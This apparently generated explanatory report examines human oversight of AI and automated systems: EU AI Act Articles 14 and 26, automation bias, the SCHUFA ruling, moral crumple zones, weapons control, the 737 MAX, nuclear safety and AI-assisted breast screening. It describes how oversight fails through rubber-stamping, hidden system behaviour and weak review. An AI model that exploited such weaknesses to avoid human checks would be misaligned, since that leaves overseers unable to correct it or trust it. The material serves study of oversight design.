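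Between 2016 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme compared the income that welfare recipients had reported with tax records and sent out debt notices where the two differed. Employees were formally responsible for checking the notices, but the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) reports that many processed them without proper review, partly because management rewarded the number of notices more than their accuracy.

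Some employees put their employer's interests first even without a target. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran experiments on hiring and lending decisions with 1,400 professionals. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others from a system that was not. The professionals did not tend to prefer the fair recommendations, and they generally put the company's interests ahead of fairness. A loan officer with the power to correct discriminatory software may therefore not want to use it.

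Overseers can also give their authority away without noticing. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) drew on interviews with 14 experts in security and AI. It found that as AI agents prove useful, operators review them less critically and gradually hand over decisions they never meant to delegate.

### What Article 14 of the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, legally requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. These include safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices, and systems used in sensitive areas such as education, employment, credit and asylum. The Act divides this duty between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. If a bank buys software to assess loan applications, the software firm is the provider, the bank is the deployer, and the overseer might be a loan officer.

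Paragraph 1 of the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the rule as it stood in July 2026, obliges the software firm to design the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. Under paragraph 2, the purpose of this oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. Paragraph 3 requires the amount of oversight to match the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The firm can build safeguards into the software, specify measures for the bank to take, or both.

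Paragraph 4 lists what the loan officer must be able to do. The examples in the right-hand column are not in the law.

| Point | The overseer must be able to | Example |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Notice a sudden rise in refusals of self-employed applicants |
| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | Remember that a precise-looking score can be wrong |
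| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Know whether a score of 70 is a probability or a ranking |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Grant a loan that the software would refuse |
| (e) | Intervene, or halt the system in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure | Suspend all automatic refusals while someone investigates |

Point (d) gives power over a single decision and point (e) over the whole system. Both apply only "as appropriate and proportionate", so people can dispute how much power is enough. For the bank, a safe state could simply mean holding applications until the next day.

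Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each of them would wrongly accept 20% of false matches and they judge independently, both will accept only 4%. If the second person just follows the first, the figure stays near 20%, so the protection depends mostly on the checks being separate. National or EU lawmakers can waive the two-person rule if they consider it disproportionate in policing, migration, border control or asylum, where a false match can lead to someone being detained.

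A stop button doesn't help a loan officer whose manager forbids using it. Article 14 doesn't address this problem because it mostly covers how the provider builds and delivers the system. The European Commission's *Article 26* covers the deployer, in this case the bank. The bank must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If it has reason to think that the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use. A manager who banned overrides, as some did in Poland, would struggle to claim that the staff had the necessary authority.

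### The postponed timetable

As of December 2026, no company has to comply with Article 14 or Article 26. Both were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a few days earlier the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them.

| System | Oversight duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Systems for sensitive areas, such as credit or education | 2 December 2027 |
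| Safety components of regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |
| Other older systems | Only after a significant change in design |

The last row could matter more than the delay. If a firm first sells its loan software in November 2027, it can keep selling the software, and banks can keep using it, without these duties as long as the design stays the same.

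The postponement happened mainly because technical standards were late. These standards tell companies in detail how to comply, and a company that follows them can presume it has met the law. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

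The Omnibus also weakened a general duty to train staff in using AI. Companies must now help their employees learn about AI but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The stricter requirement to train overseers of high-risk systems remains in Article 26.

### Decisions that people merely adopt

Since 2018, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, that a law authorises or that the person has explicitly agreed to. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

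In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for organisations to get around the word "solely" in Article 22 by having an employee click "approve". A German woman had been refused a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave the bank a score for how likely she was to repay. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a score and that the bank had made the decision, but a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise neither company would have been answerable under Article 22, because the automated step was SCHUFA's and the decision was the bank's.

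Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, conclude from this ruling that a decision can count as automated if the automated result was decisive, even if the person responsible had real power to decide otherwise. A bank could therefore comply fully with Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act, with a trained loan officer and a working override, and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR.

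The ruling does not define "strongly". The EDPS cites an audit that found police officers followed the recommendation of VioGén, Spanish software that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. Like Claude Code users' 97% approval rate, that figure alone does not show whether the officers had stopped thinking for themselves. Laux and Ruschemeier consider it almost impossible for an outsider to prove that a human really made a particular decision.

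The GDPR may also change. On 21 October 2026, national governments agreed their position on simplifying the data protection rules, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026).

### Writing a psychological bias into law

Point (b) of Article 14 is, to Laux and Ruschemeier's knowledge, the first provision of EU law to mention a cognitive bias. It mentions only automation bias, although people also reject good advice from software. Laux and Ruschemeier infer from this that lawmakers worry less about a person wrongly overruling a machine than about one wrongly following it. That choice protects human authority, but a cautious provider could design its software so that loan officers overrule it too often, and the extra mistakes would harm applicants.

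The provider also does not control most causes of the bias. It designs the screen and writes the instructions, but the bank decides how many files an officer handles, how tired the officer is by evening and whether anyone reviews the results. Article 26 does not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the two articles should be read together, so that each company is responsible for the causes it controls. This is a sensible reading, but no court will test it until the duties apply.

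Another weakness is that the law requires only awareness of automation bias. A provider might think it enough to add a paragraph about it to the manual. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that Article 14 calls for *effective* oversight, so a provider should have to check that its measures work. The experiments on warnings support their argument, since a general warning did not reliably reduce errors.

Proving a breach would be hard, because a single bad decision is not enough to show automation bias. Researchers detect it by comparing many decisions under controlled conditions, which is too slow and expensive for most lawsuits. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine the records that the Act requires companies to keep. If the time stamps showed that an officer had approved 200 loan decisions in an hour, or one every 18 seconds, an expert could reasonably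 doubt that the officer had read them.

Courts would often also need to know what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier use an example from Langer and colleagues in which software selects candidates for job interviews. Its provider treats the selection as unfair if any group's selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's rate. The software picks three of ten women and four of ten men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the selection fails the provider's test. But one more woman would have made the rates equal, and EU discrimination law depends on context more than on a fixed percentage. The outcome doesn't show whether an overseer who accepts the list trusted the software blindly or made a reasonable judgement.

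Laux and Ruschemeier also point out a gap in the Act's coverage. A provider can keep a system for a sensitive area out of the high-risk category by deciding that it poses no significant risk, for example because it is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper review. No authority checks this decision in advance. Automation bias is a reason to doubt the decision, because software meant only to support a person's judgement can end up determining it. Yet the duty to guard against automation bias applies only to systems already in the high-risk category.

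The main proposal is that the technical standards refer to current research on automation bias, perhaps with a checklist of causes and remedies that psychologists have verified. Companies would then have to keep up as the evidence changes, which a fixed legal text cannot ensure.

### Assumptions about human oversight

The EDPS lists twelve assumptions that lead organisations to expect too much of human oversight. Three are that overseers have authority, have the means to override the system and intend to protect the people affected. The EDPS cites Ofqual, the Polish job centres and Robodebt as counterexamples to these three, and gives a case against each of the other nine.

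| Assumption | Case against it |
|---|---|
| The system will meet only the conditions its designers expected | A Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky in 2016, and the driver died |
| The system will hand over unusual cases to a person | Babylon Health's symptom checker missed signs of heart attacks |
| Automation does not influence human judgement | Radiologists read mammograms less accurately after wrong AI suggestions |
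| A decision is not automated if a person supervises it | Police in Durham, England, often followed software that rated suspects' risk of reoffending |
| People and machines work better together | Boeing 737 MAX pilots could not correct an automatic system that pushed the nose down, and two aircraft crashed |
| Explanations improve oversight | Clinicians chose antidepressants less accurately when wrong advice came with simple explanations |
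| Oversight can make up for a system's defects | IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended unsafe treatments, and many doctors lacked the time or knowledge to challenge it |
| Overseers know what to do | Judges and police in the Basque Country lacked training in reading a risk score for domestic violence |
| Overseers are able to do it | The safety driver of an Uber test car was watching a television show when the car killed a pedestrian in 2018 |

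The EDPS chose these cases because they went wrong, so they show that each assumption can fail but not how often. Some also fit their assumption loosely. Boeing, for example, had left the automatic system out of the pilots' manuals, so that case has at least as much to do with missing information as with teamwork between people and machines. The list is most useful as a set of questions for an organisation to answer before it relies on a human check.

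### How oversight can excuse a bad system

Oversight rules may do harm if people often cannot do what the rules expect of them. Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argued this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), after reviewing 41 such policies.

Suppose a court system considers buying software that predicts which defendants will reoffend. Critics object that it makes too many errors to decide who stays in jail. The government overcomes the objection by requiring a judge to make the final decision, but this does not make the software more accurate. If judges cannot tell its good predictions from its bad ones, the rule has made a faulty system acceptable without making it safer. Green adds that such rules let both the agency and the software company avoid responsibility, because each can say that a human was in charge.

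Green would shift the burden of proof to agencies that want to use algorithms. Before using one, an agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and present evidence that people can oversee it as proposed. The public and its representatives would then have to approve the plan. The EDPS describes a related proposal by Johann Laux, called "institutionalised distrust", in which the rules assume that people may make mistakes or act in their own interest. Organisations would have to justify each system in writing, rotate the people who supervise it, involve several people in decisions and answer to the courts.

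The argument is strongest where people would reject the system without a human check. It is weaker where an agency would have used the software anyway, since even a poor check then stops some errors. Green's remedy also relies on human judgement, and a public body can misjudge an algorithm. But the body would have months to weigh the evidence, whereas a judge may have minutes for each defendant.

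### Moral crumple zones

When a supervised system fails, people tend to blame whoever was closest to it. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this pattern after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. Elish argued that the human operator of a complex automated system can take the moral and legal blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the companies behind it. Two of Elish's main examples are Three Mile Island and Air France Flight 447, where the people at the controls faced misleading signals that others had designed.

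The 2018 Uber crash followed the same pattern. Federal investigators found that the driver was too distracted to act in time, but also that Uber had done too little to make sure its drivers kept watching. People struggle to keep watching for long when a car nearly always drives itself. In 2019, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

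The driver may still share the blame, because someone whose only job is to watch the road should not be looking at a phone. Responsibility can fall on several people at once, and Elish is concerned with how it is divided. If a company can expect its operators to take the blame, it has less reason to fix the conditions that made their mistakes likely. When investigators find that a controller missed an alert, the EDPS recommends that they ask why the system produced more alerts than anyone could manage.

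Naming one employee as the overseer could create a new crumple zone, meaning a person who takes the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. The AI Act reduces this danger by placing its duties and fines on the provider and the deployer, not the individual overseer, but a bank could still dismiss a loan officer it had named as overseer.

### Meaningful human control of weapons

The AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military purposes. The debate about weapons has centred on "meaningful human control", a standard that campaigners and diplomats have discussed at the United Nations since 2013. Most of them agree that pressing a button without knowing what will happen is not enough, but they disagree about what the standard requires.

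*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, proposes two conditions for meaningful human control. The first, tracking, requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. If a commander's reason for an attack is to destroy a missile launcher without hurting civilians, then the arrival of a school bus beside the launcher should stop the attack. A weapon that would strike anyway fails the condition, even if a person approved its launch an hour earlier.

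The other condition, tracing, requires that the outcome be traceable to at least one person who understands what the system can do and accepts that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. That person may be a designer, a commander or an operator. If the designer understands the weapon but doesn't know where the army will use it, and the operator knows the place but doesn't understand the weapon, then perhaps nobody meets the condition.

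On this account, human approval of every action is neither necessary nor enough for control. A ship's automatic defence against incoming missiles could be under human control without anyone approving each shot, if its designers and commander have limited it to situations they understand. But the conditions are hard to apply because people disagree about which moral reasons count and how well a system must respond to them.

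The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires that weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American officials have explained that this does not require manual control of the weapon, because a commander can exercise judgement by deciding when, where and why to use it. The wording suits missile defence, where waiting for approval could be fatal, but it sets no minimum level of human judgement.

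Reports about Lavender, an Israeli military targeting system, show that a required human approval can involve very little review. The journalist Yuval Abraham (2024), in the magazine +972, quoted an intelligence officer who said they spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was male. Abraham's sources said that the system had marked up to 37,000 people and was wrong in about 10% of cases. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said that its analysts examined each target independently.

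If the officers' account is accurate, a human was in the loop for every strike and tracking still failed, because checking a target's sex could not reveal most of the reasons not to attack. Whether tracing also failed is less clear. The officers may not have understood the system well enough, but the commanders who reportedly knew its error rate and approved its use arguably did.

Governments have begun to make political commitments about human control. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. After Donald Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks contained this agreement. In China's more general account, described by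 Catherine Thorbecke in December 2026, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Even if both governments accept Bessent's version, the requirement is weak because a person who approves a decision in 20 seconds is still "involved".

### The case for legal duties

Without a legal duty, a company can sell a system that nobody can stop, and a manager can forbid staff to overrule it. A legal duty establishes in advance who must prevent this. It can also shift blame away from the person closest to the failure. When a technician at Knight Capital missed a server while installing new software, the SEC penalised the firm, because the law required the firm to have controls that would catch such a mistake.

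A legal duty can also make it less risky for a reviewer to object. The reviewer who stayed silent below an 80% chance of error did so because needless objections were punished more heavily than missed errors. If the employer can be fined for missed errors, it has a reason to stop punishing needless objections, and the reviewer's threshold should move back towards 9%. An employee whose manager bans overrides can point out that the law requires overseers to have authority. Under Article 22, an applicant can also contest a refusal, which forces someone to look at a case that a busy reviewer might have let through.

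These benefits depend on enforcement and on whether stopping the system is practical. The duty to suspend a dangerous system would be little help to the insurer that could settle only 2.5% of its claims by hand. Green's objection still applies to any duty that a company can meet just by having a person present.

Planted tests, like those for automated reviewers, could let a regulator check whether oversight is "effective". The EDPS recommends threat image projection, used in airport security, as a model. It inserts pictures of fictional weapons into X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable times and immediately shows screeners whether they caught them. A bank could test its loan officers in the same way, using invented applications that contain known errors. A court would then have a record of how many errors the officers catch, and would not have to infer from time stamps whether they were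 paying attention.

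## How aviation, nuclear power and medicine keep control

Flying on an airliner is extremely safe, even though pilots follow false warnings, lose practice at flying by hand and sometimes misunderstand what their aircraft are doing. In *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (2024), Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT estimated that a passenger's risk of dying fell by a factor of almost 40, from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022, even though the later period includes two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. In 2024, the airline association IATA counted seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights, or one in about 5.8 million.

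Cockpits became much more automated over those decades. Better engines, weather forecasts and collision warnings also made flying safer, so oversight of automation doesn't explain all of the improvement. But the record shows that an industry can be safe even when the people supervising its machines often make mistakes.

### How aviation catches mistakes

Before an aircraft can carry passengers, its manufacturer has to convince a regulator, such as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), that the design is safe. This process is called certification. Engineers list the ways each system could fail and classify each failure by its effect. Failures with worse effects have to be rarer.

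| Class | Effect | Highest acceptable frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Noticeably smaller safety margins or a heavier workload for the crew | 1 in 100,000 flight hours |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million flight hours |
| Catastrophic | Usually the loss of the aircraft and many deaths | 1 in a billion flight hours |

Regulators derived the last figure from past accidents. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these. To do no worse, a new aircraft's systems could cause at most one serious accident per 10 million flight hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft might have 100 catastrophic faults and divided this allowance equally among them, which gives each fault a limit of one in a billion per flight hour. They also require that no single failure, however unlikely,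 be able to cause a catastrophe.

Airliners fly with two pilots. One flies while the other monitors the instruments and speaks up about mistakes. Since the 1980s, airlines have trained junior pilots to challenge their captains and captains to listen.

Pilots also return to a simulator, typically every six months, to practise emergencies that most of them will never face in flight. This partly makes up for the practice that automation takes away, but only for the emergencies that trainers choose to include. After two stall accidents in 2009, Air France Flight 447 and a crash near Buffalo, New York, the FAA required American airlines to make their pilots practise recovering from full stalls.

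Airlines also learn from mistakes that hurt nobody. In December 1974, a TWA crew misunderstood when they could descend, and their airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's. In 1976, NASA began running a confidential reporting system for the whole American industry. Admitting a mistake is less risky under this system because NASA removes the names from reports, and the FAA generally does not penalise people for unintentional violations that they report within ten days.

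Accident investigators are independent of the people who approved the aircraft. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) told the Senate that it neither sets operating standards nor certifies equipment. It therefore has no approvals to defend, but it also can't force the FAA to follow its recommendations. An international agreement gives the lead to the country where the accident happened and lets other countries take part. After a 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in 2018, Indonesia investigated and Australia appointed a representative, according to ATSB's *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain*.

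### What the 737 MAX software did

The 737 MAX passed through this system of checks, yet two of the planes crashed within five months, killing 346 people. The most detailed account is *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote after an 18-month investigation.

Boeing gave the MAX larger engines than the previous 737 and mounted them in a different position, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the nose seemed too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, an adjustable surface on the tail, to push the nose down.

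The aircraft had two sensors to measure its angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the air. MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor wrongly showed a high angle, the software pushed the nose down in normal flight. If the pilots raised the nose again, MCAS could push it down again.

Relying on one sensor seemed acceptable because Boeing counted on the pilots to correct any malfunction. Boeing classified an unwanted activation as "major", not catastrophic. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* quotes the Indonesian investigators' finding that the assumptions about pilots were wrong and inconsistent with this classification. Boeing had followed FAA guidance that pilots would react within three seconds (the House committee says four). But in a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds and described the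 result as catastrophic.

The safety calculation therefore included human oversight. If pilots might not respond in time, one bad sensor could cause a catastrophe, which the rules forbid. Suppose a sensor gives a false reading once in 100,000 flight hours. In a year, a fleet that flies a million hours would have about ten false readings, and its safety would depend on ten crews responding correctly. If the software acted only when both sensors on a plane agreed, and the sensors failed independently, both would fail in the same hour about once in 10,000 years across the fleet.

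### What Boeing did not tell pilots

Most pilots of the MAX did not know that MCAS existed. In 2013, Boeing employees decided to describe it as an addition to an older system because, according to the minutes of their meeting, calling it new might mean "a greater certification and training impact". In March 2016, managers approved a redesign that let MCAS move the stabiliser further at low speeds. Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The House committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

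An alert that the two sensors disagreed could have helped pilots work out what was wrong. Boeing had included one as a standard feature, but because of a software error it worked only on aircraft with an optional display. More than 80% of the fleet lacked a working alert. Boeing discovered the error in August 2017, planned to fix it in 2020 and told neither airlines nor the FAA until after the first crash. The manual it gave the Indonesian airline Lion Air described the alert as though it worked.

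Boeing also had a financial reason to keep training short. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million on each MAX if the FAA required simulator training for pilots who already flew the previous model. Southwest had ordered 200 aircraft and had an option on 191 more, so the requirement could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million. The FAA instead accepted a computer course that it expected to take about two hours.

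### How certification missed the danger

The FAA has too few staff to check every part of an aircraft, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to do part of the work for it. They know the design better than an outsider, but their employer pays them and wants the aircraft approved. At least four of these employees knew that the test pilot had taken more than ten seconds, and the House committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. One had asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. Another concern, about repeated activations, came up after a test flight in 2016, and colleagues dismissed it.

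In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the authorised employees who responded said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29% were worried about the consequences of reporting it. The rules did not require Boeing to disclose some of the information it withheld from the FAA, and the committee took this as a reason to change them.

Nobody who approved MCAS seems to have fully understood it. The MAX's chief project engineer told the committee's staff that, when he approved the redesign, he did not know that MCAS used a single sensor, that it could activate repeatedly or that the test pilot had reacted so slowly. Boeing did not repeat its analysis of possible failures after the redesign. *FAA failed to properly review 737 MAX jet anti-stall system* (Shepardson and Freed, 2019) reports that an international panel of regulators found that the certification documents never evaluated MCAS as a complete and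 integrated function. The panel also concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work on it properly (AIN, *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report*, 2019). The FAA could have refused to approve the aircraft, but it lacked the information that would have given it a reason to.

### The two crashes

On 28 October 2018, MCAS pushed down the nose of a Lion Air 737 MAX because a newly installed sensor gave false readings. A third pilot, travelling in the cockpit as a passenger, recognised what was happening and told the crew to switch off the electric power to the stabiliser. They landed safely. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention that the crew had cut power to the stabiliser.

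The next day, the same aircraft took off with a different crew. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots fought it, and the aircraft crashed 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. The earlier crew had found a remedy for the failure, but the log did not include the information the next crew needed.

In December, the FAA estimated that without a fix to MCAS, the fleet might have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, with more than 2,900 deaths. It let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. On 10 March 2019, another false sensor reading brought down an Ethiopian Airlines MAX, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the fleet three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had acted.

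Boeing and the FAA were not responsible for everything that went wrong. According to the AirlineRatings headline, the Indonesian investigators also found fault with the airline and the pilots. But the NTSB noted that both crews had faced several alarms at once and had not reacted as Boeing and the FAA had assumed. The committee report was written by one party's staff and deserves some caution, but the international panel commissioned by the FAA itself made similar criticisms.

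When the FAA allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020, MCAS compared readings from both sensors and could activate only once per event, and pilots had to train for it in a simulator. Aviation's process for learning from accidents led to these changes, but only after a second crash that could have been prevented using evidence from the first.

### How nuclear plants gain time

A nuclear plant's protection system shuts down the reactor automatically if the pressure, temperature or power goes beyond a set limit, even if no one has noticed the dangerous reading. It usually does this by inserting control rods, which stop the chain reaction within seconds.

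MCAS acted on one sensor, but a reactor's protection system commonly has four channels measuring the same thing and shuts the reactor down if any two of them call for it. Suppose each channel has a 1% chance of failing to respond when it should. The shutdown fails only if at least three channels fail. If *p* is the chance that one channel fails, the chance of that is:

4*p*³(1 − *p*) + *p*⁴

With *p* at 1%, this is about four in a million. Requiring two channels also makes needless shutdowns rarer. If each channel has a 1% chance of giving a false alarm, a system that shuts down on any single alarm would do so needlessly about 4% of the time, compared with about 0.06% for a system that needs two. These figures hold only if the channels fail independently, so engineers separate the channels' cables and power supplies, and sometimes use different types of equipment.

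Most reactors have four barriers between the radioactive material and the public: the solid fuel, the metal tubes around it, the steel vessel and pipes that hold the cooling water, and the containment building. The containment building held at Three Mile Island, but the reactor at Chernobyl had none, and the 1986 explosion spread radioactive material across Europe.

Regulators also license the people who run reactors. In the United States, operators must pass a written examination and an operating test. Their licences last six years, and they must keep training and taking tests throughout. Many American plants train their operating crews for about one week in every five or six. Bainbridge thought the most successful automated systems might need this kind of spending on rarely used skills.

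Even trained operators can misread a sudden emergency, so designers try to give them time to think. Germany, which closed its last reactors in 2023, applied a 30-minute rule: if a plant had an accident that it was designed to withstand, automatic systems had to control the accident without action by operators for at least the first half-hour. The AP1000, a newer American design, can keep its core cool for 72 hours after such an accident without operators or outside power, because gravity and natural circulation move the cooling water.

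A grace period means operators don't need to act quickly, but it does not stop them from doing so, as when the operators at Three Mile Island cut back the emergency pumps. It therefore works best when operators know about it and have been trained to use the time to find out what is wrong.

Nuclear power has a mixed record. Severe accidents have wrecked five reactors at commercial power plants: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. The world's power reactors have run for a combined 20,000 years or so, which is about 4,000 years for each reactor wrecked. If the roughly 440 reactors now running failed at that rate, one would suffer a severe accident about every nine years. At Fukushima, the reactors that were running shut down automatically after the earthquake in 2011, but several safeguards shared a weakness and failed together when the tsunami flooded the backup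 generators that powered the reactors' cooling.

Nuclear power still does well when measured by deaths. Hannah Ritchie (2020), in *What are the safest and cleanest sources of energy?*, estimated that it causes 0.03 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, including those from Chernobyl and Fukushima, compared with about 25 for coal. Most coal deaths come from air pollution, so the comparison reflects the danger of coal as well as the safety of reactors.

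### Dividing the work of breast screening

Medicine as a whole is a poor example of reliable control. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) cites an estimate that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable about 795,000 people a year in the United States. But medicine can test a way of working on thousands of people before adopting it, which aviation and nuclear power can rarely do. The Swedish MASAI trial tested the use of AI in breast screening this way.

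In European screening programmes, two radiologists normally read each mammogram (breast X-ray). Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI researchers randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to this standard method or to screening with AI. The second method divided the work using a risk score from 1 to 10, which the AI gave to each woman's images, with about a tenth of all examinations at each score (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*).

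| Score | Who read the images |
|---|---|
| 1–9 | One radiologist |
| 10 | Two radiologists |
| Highest 1% of all examinations | Two radiologists, who were told to recall the woman for further tests unless the AI's finding was obviously false |

For scores of 8 and above, the AI also marked suspicious areas on the images. The software hid these marks at first, and the researchers told radiologists to turn them on only after reading the images themselves. This let the radiologists form their own view first, which should reduce automation bias. It could not remove the bias entirely, because the radiologists could see the risk score from the start, and a low score might have made them less careful.

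The reduction in work follows from the design. If nine women in ten need one reading and one in ten needs two, the average is 1.1 readings per woman, 45% fewer than with two readings for everyone. The measured reduction was 44.2%.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. They counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a woman's screening found nothing and before her next screening, or within two years. Radiologists missed some of these cancers at the screening, and others grew quickly afterward.

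| | With AI | Standard method |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

With AI, the radiologists found 76 more cancers while doing 48,444 fewer readings, and they recalled only seven more women who turned out not to have cancer. The trial was large and randomised and counted real cancers, so it is strong evidence that people and AI can work well together.

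The evidence on missed cancers is less decisive. The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the new method if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more, and the result only just met that standard. It shows that the method was not much worse on this measure, but doesn't prove that it was better.

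Screening found 76 more cancers, but the number of interval cancers fell by only about 11. Many of the other extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, when treatment might have been harder. But some might never have caused any harm, and finding those leads to needless treatment. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the least aggressive form of very early cancer, and *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, interprets the extra cancers as a sign of benefit. Sánchez is more cautious, because the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or needless diagnoses.

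The trial also can't show which part of the design mattered most. The gain may have come from the choice of cases for a second reading, the marks on the images or the instruction to recall women with the highest scores. All the women came from one region of Sweden, where 16 radiologists read images from one make of X-ray machine with one version of one AI system. Most of the radiologists were very experienced, and results could be worse elsewhere.

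The same approach may not suit other medical work. Sánchez's review found that AI helped doctors with well-defined detection tasks, but not in the one randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis it identified. In that trial, doctors who could use the language model GPT-4 scored 76%, doctors without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Giving doctors access to GPT-4 was not enough to make them use it well. GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones may lead to different results.

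In the MASAI trial, radiologists served as a fallback, reading in the standard way the 342 examinations that the AI software failed to analyse. A screening programme that had used AI to cut its staff by 44% could not fall back on standard reading if the AI stopped working altogether, because it would need almost twice as many readings as its remaining radiologists could provide.

### What these sectors have in common

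Airliners, nuclear plants and the MASAI trial share five conditions that make human control easier.

| Condition | Airliners | Nuclear plants | MASAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded task | Fly within tested limits of speed, height and weather | Produce heat within limits of temperature and pressure | Decide which women need further tests |
| Slow change | One design flies for decades | One plant runs for decades | One version of the AI throughout |
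| Known failure modes | Engineers list and classify failures before approval | Engineers design for a defined set of accidents | Missed cancers and false alarms |
| Failures that people can survive and study | Incident reports and flight recorders | Automatic shutdowns, with barriers that limit the damage | A cancer registry that reveals missed cases |
| A regulator able to say no | Can refuse approval or ground a fleet | Can refuse a licence or close a plant | An ethics authority had to approve the trial |

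The conditions support one another. People can list most of the ways a bounded task can fail, and slow change keeps the list accurate. If people survive a failure, they can add it to the list. A regulator can then require everyone to apply the lesson, including companies that would save money by ignoring it.

For the 737 MAX, some of these conditions held only on paper. The design had changed slowly for half a century, which made a late and important change look minor. Engineers had a list of failures but misclassified one. The regulator had the power to refuse approval but relied on the manufacturer for the facts. Regulators in other countries eventually grounded the aircraft, so it helped that more than one authority could do so.

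This list of conditions comes from sectors that mostly succeed, so it can't show that every condition is necessary or that the five together are enough. These sectors also spend a great deal on safety, and repeated disasters would drive away their customers or lead governments to close them. But the list fits some failures elsewhere. Knight Capital had a bounded task, but it changed its trading software quickly, and no outside authority checked the new code before it went live.

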